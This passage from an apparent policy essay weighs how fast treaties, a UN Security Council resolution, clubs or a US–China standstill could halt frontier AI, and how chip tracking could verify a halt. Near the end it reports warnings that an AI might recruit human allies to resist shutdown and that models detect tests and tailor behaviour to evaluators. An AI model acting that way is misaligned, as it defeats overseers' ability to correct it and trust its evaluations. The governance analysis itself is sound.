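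The deadline is just as uncertain. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research, because such a system might quickly produce superintelligence. If Lifland and colleagues are right that this milestone will arrive in 2027, a halt would have to begin by then. To meet a December 2027 deadline, an agency that took as long to establish as the IAEA would have had to get started by April 2024, and a club would have to hold its first meeting by March 2027.

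A deadline also suggests that an agency is useful one day and useless the next. Christiano's forecast spreads the risk over time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a takeover is the same each month and reaches 50 per cent after three years. The chance that a takeover happens before governments finish is then 1 − 2^(−m/36), where m is the number of months they take. That gives 16 per cent for a nine-month club, 57 per cent for a 44-month treaty and 80 per cent for an 83-month one. (It also gives 21 per cent for the first year, which fits Christiano's view that the risk at full speed is well over 10 per cent.)

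On these assumptions, a treaty that took as long as the IAEA's would still arrive in time in 43 per cent of cases, so it would not be pointless even if it missed the 2029 deadline. But relying on it alone would be reckless, and a faster temporary measure would remove much of the risk in the meantime.

### The routes compared

Besides being set up quickly, an AI halt agency must bind the United States and China and be able to find out whether they are complying.

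| Route | Speed | Does it bind the United States and China? | Can it verify a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN specialized agency | WHO took 38–40 months | Only if they ratify | Only if its founding treaty provides for inspection |
| Security Council resolution | Months, once the permanent members agree | Yes in law, but each can veto enforcement | Only with inspectors from somewhere else |
| Separate treaty | From 44 months to over 13 years | Only if they ratify | Yes, and better than the others |
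| Club | 9–14 months to agree rules | By political promise only | Not by itself |
| US–China standstill that others join | Possibly weeks | By political promise at first | Partly at first, better once inspectors have access |

A new UN specialized agency would be as slow to establish as a treaty and would have many members, most of them with no advanced AI to halt. A separate treaty can have fewer members and stricter rules. Neither route makes it easier to get the United States to ratify.

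### A Security Council resolution

If the United States and China had already agreed on a halt, and Russia, France and the United Kingdom did not use their vetoes, the Security Council could extend it to every UN member without waiting for any legislature to ratify a treaty. This would take about three months if the Council moved as fast as it did to create the Yugoslavia tribunal.

A resolution without an expiry date would also be hard to undo. It would remain in force until the Council voted to end it, and any permanent member could veto that decision, just as it could have vetoed the original resolution. But China or the United States could still stop complying and veto any punishment.

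The Council is much less useful before the two countries agree. President Trump has rejected international rules for AI, and China said in 1993 that creating a tribunal by resolution set no precedent. Even a unanimous resolution would not produce inspectors or the domestic laws that would let governments switch off private data centres.

A resolution would therefore work best as a second step, to bring in other countries after a US–China deal.

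### A standstill between the United States and China

In a standstill, the two governments would stop first and negotiate the details afterwards. The AI Futures Project proposed something similar in July 2026 in a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, which would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). In *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, each country first publicly declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world pauses new training runs, probably using checks that chips are only running existing models. After a long negotiation, training resumes under joint rules that require companies to show one another their research.

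The 1958 nuclear testing moratorium shows that governments can stop very quickly, but also that one of them can secretly prepare to start again.

Other countries would have to join a pause fairly soon. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues roughly estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. If a pause delayed the deadline by two years, a treaty needed by December 2029 would be needed by December 2031, and governments could start as late as April 2028 at the IAEA's pace.

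Two years is much less than the 44 months the IAEA's statute took. The United States and China would have to bring in the remaining developers faster than that, by restricting chip sales, imposing sanctions or passing a Security Council resolution. Scher and colleagues think the two countries could attract nearly all other states or, if necessary, suppress their AI projects.

The harder problem is getting the United States and China to agree on a deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A offers China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China will not accept permanent second place, and recommends that the United States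 use the threat of "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

Some observers are more hopeful. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) notes that governments as different as China, Brazil and South Korea have all published risk frameworks or passed laws. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

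Even if countries agreed about the danger, they could still disagree about the relative positions in which a halt would leave them, a problem that contributed to the failure of the nuclear talks of 1946. A halt would preserve an American lead, at least for a while, so China would probably want something in return. Negotiators could agree on those terms before the halt, but that would use up some of the time that stopping first is supposed to save.

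### Whether monitoring can keep up with the law

The fastest routes could produce an agreement before anyone had the equipment to check compliance with it. Plan A relies on verification technology that would take one to two years to develop, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). Scher and colleagues estimate two to five years for good tamper-resistant devices inside chips. If engineers began in December 2026, development could take until the end of 2028 under the first estimate and the end of 2031 under the second. Installing the technology in existing data centres would take additional time.

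Developing the devices need not delay a treaty, because engineers could finish them while negotiators worked on the text and legislatures debated it. But the equipment would take longer to prepare than a nine-month club or a sudden standstill, so governments would have to begin with cruder methods, such as cameras and resident inspectors.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, technical proofs and computing infrastructure. The group, which includes researchers from both countries, concludes that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, and emphasizes research that both sides can trust. China might reject a monitoring device designed entirely in California even if it worked perfectly, so the two countries may need to develop it together.

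The chips are easier to find because few companies make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. To locate the chips, governments could combine sales records with intelligence, electricity data and whistleblower reports.

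Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that under the plan, American and Chinese auditors would each know the location of at least 98.5 per cent of the other country's chips. If a country had the equivalent of a million H100 chips, the remaining 1.5 per cent would be 15,000 chips, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size that MIRI's draft forbids, in under 19 hours. Plan A predicts that a secret Chinese project would fail if the checks work properly. A halt with MIRI's much lower limits would need more complete tracking, or would have to raise those limits.

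Waiting could also make a halt harder to monitor. Plan A assumes about ten years before untrackable computing becomes feasible. Scher and colleagues warn that some advances, such as cheaper hardware or a wider chip supply chain, could make reliable monitoring impossible.

Belfield thinks an "IAEA for AI" may take years or decades to establish, but proposes building it in phases from existing bodies. Government institutes would first test advanced models, then form a network, agree on safeguards at AI summits, monitor compliance and finally try out inspections of data centres. Scholefield and colleagues would also give the network authority to pause development. Governments completed the first two phases fairly quickly but have made much less progress on the later ones, which require countries to give outsiders access.

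### National and corporate substitutes

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, thinks agreeing on an international project could take a long time, and he proposed an alternative in 2025. Under his "open global investment" model, one or more companies would develop advanced AI within their host government's rules, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in those companies.

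He has good reasons for preferring this. The law already protects shareholders, and courts have long experience of applying it, whereas an international AI organization would be untested. Foreign governments would get votes, profits and a say in what the companies sell. Countries that owned part of the leading company would have slightly less reason to race against it. The current situation is already fairly close to this model, so governments would not need to invent much.

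Bostrom's proposal, though, is for a way to build advanced AI rather than an agency to halt it. The host government could shut down development until companies met its safety standards, but foreign shareholders could not inspect data centres to check that the companies had stopped. Bostrom expects that rivals such as China might run their own projects anyway, and suggests that governments could add arms control agreements. Negotiating those agreements would involve the same slow diplomacy.

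National laws are still the quickest way to stop the companies in one country, and voters might support them. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) quotes a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but also argues that a slowdown by one country would not work. If Scher and colleagues are right, an American slowdown would gain only about six months, which is nearly enough time to form a club but a short time for a treaty.

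Companies can move even faster. In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments, which Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. This order is sensible because a voluntary pause will probably last only as long as the least willing company keeps to it.

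### Starting talks now

David Manheim, the policy researcher who blamed the pandemic agreement's troubles on a lack of shared aims, thinks governments should begin immediately because diplomacy is slow. They need a clear common goal, which for AI would be that nobody builds superintelligence until it is safe, but they can work out technical rules such as thresholds and inspections as they negotiate. Many treaties also let members update these rules later. Manheim thinks even people who expect fully general AI to take a decade should be terrified at how late the discussion is.

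If an AI halt agency takes as long to get from proposal to inspections as the IAEA did, governments have less than two years left to propose one and still meet the ten-year deadline.

Starting early is not always enough, however. Governments spent decades on a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and the extra time did not help while they disagreed about inspection. Manheim concedes that the world was lucky with nuclear weapons, because countries built them slowly for two decades while governments worked out the first treaties. AI developers may not allow that much time.

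Still, early talks would take little effort compared with the potential loss, and the preparations could be useful even without a treaty in force, as the test ban's monitoring network has been.

### Waiting for a crisis

MIRI is preparing for a moment when governments have the political will for a halt. Scher and colleagues write that leaders will then need measures that are ready to negotiate and adopt quickly. On this view, historical averages are too pessimistic because they are based mostly on cases where governments were not frightened.

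In a 2023 online forum post, Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated how long the United States and China would take to sign an agreement banning risky AI training runs. Inspections and checks on chips would enforce the ban. He counted from the moment when policymakers and the public became so worried about extreme risks that drastic measures were possible. His best guess was about four years, with a 90 per cent interval of two to eight years.

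He started from the average length of past negotiations:

| Type of agreement | Average years | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| American–Soviet and American–Russian nuclear arms control | 3.4 | 10% |
| First agreements on main categories of nuclear weapons | 3.9 | 20% |
| IAEA safeguards agreements with richer countries | 9.4 | 20% |
| All multilateral agreements since 1945 | 2.9 | 20% |
| Multilateral security agreements that a great power proposed | 3.2 | 30% |

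The weighted average is 4.5 years, or 3.3 years without the safeguards agreements. Guest reduced the 4.5-year figure a little, mainly because fear should make leaders hurry.

If the shared alarm came in December 2026, Guest's estimate would put the signature in December 2030, with a range from December 2028 to December 2034. All three dates fall after the year in which Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. The estimate also applies only if the governments negotiate seriously and succeed, and Guest gave that about a 40 per cent chance, even after the alarm and with a strong campaign for an agreement.

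Guest thought it 70 per cent likely that, within six months of signature, the agreement would be in force or governments would mostly be following it. The treaties behind the four large bodies in this history all took longer than that to enter into force. But Guest did not assume a formal treaty, and two frightened governments might well follow an agreement before ratifying it. A follow-up by another forecaster, *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS*, put the chance of having enough time for such an agreement at 40 per cent or more. The forecasts of November 2026 would presumably lower that figure.

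History only partly supports the idea that a crisis speeds things up. Shocks have usually started negotiations without shortening them, and inspectors have arrived within weeks only when an agency already employed them.

An AI crisis could also be unusually hard to interpret. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's warning that an AI system could recruit human allies and exploit disagreements among them. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether AI was causing the trouble or the government was abusing its power. Negotiators could lose their best chance while arguing about what had happened. The crisis might also be the takeover itself, leaving nobody to negotiate.

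### A convention that lasts one month

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes arranging the emergency negotiations in advance. In a note for Forethought, which he called work in progress, he suggests that experts define a threshold for the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI greatly speeds up technological progress. The United States would promise to pause advanced AI development for one month once a panel decided that AI had crossed the threshold. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates to a convention, which would draft treaties on AI and on the new weapons and resources that might follow from it.

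The plan would turn a gradual process into a single event that politicians could not easily ignore. The signs of danger would be much clearer by then, and the United States would lose little by taking a month if its lead was longer than that. Delegates could extend the convention if they needed more time.

A month could be enough for a conference, since the WHO and International Criminal Court conferences each took about five weeks. But their delegates arrived with drafts, and ratification took far longer than the conferences. MacAskill's convention would also need drafts prepared in advance, and a way to maintain the pause until its treaties took effect. He expects that planning the convention would encourage people to do much of the drafting beforehand, as often happens with national constitutions.

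The plan also relies on monitoring that does not exist. Countries could not "verifiably" pause on the first day unless inspectors already had access to their data centres.

MacAskill admits that the convention might come too late if AI progress became extremely fast, and suggests agreeing in advance that the pause would begin automatically. He also accepts that a month would be too long if the leading country had a very small lead. He argues that the United States could have reason to give up its advantage, because a pause would reduce the risk that rivals steal its models or attack its data centres. That is plausible, though a president who expected to win the race might prefer better security.

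One reader of the note raised the opposite danger, that governments might wait for a threshold that AI never clearly crosses and neglect the harm that builds up meanwhile. This could be a serious problem. METR's recent estimate persuaded the AI Futures Project that the explosion was close, but a panel of experts could easily disagree about whether one company's faster progress was enough reason to stop an industry.

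### Whether AI could speed up negotiations

MacAskill hopes that AI systems will help delegates think through the issues. Guest expected language models to shorten talks somewhat, for example by finding compromises that both sides could accept. AI could translate drafts, check long technical annexes for contradictions and compare hundreds of proposals overnight. The OPCW's Preparatory Commission, which ended with 63 paragraphs of unresolved issues, might have benefited from such help.

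But drafting has rarely been the main cause of delay, and a better text would not have persuaded the Soviet Union to accept inspectors. AI could also help design monitoring equipment, but the systems able to save the most time would probably be close to the ones governments were trying to stop.

Governments would also have to trust the AI systems' advice. Chinese negotiators would have little reason to rely on the most capable American models, which come from companies that a halt would restrict. Gibbs reports that, according to Christiano, AI systems can detect tests and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator's apparent preferences. A delegation could safely use such a system to check a translation but should be much more careful about asking it how strictly to limit AI.
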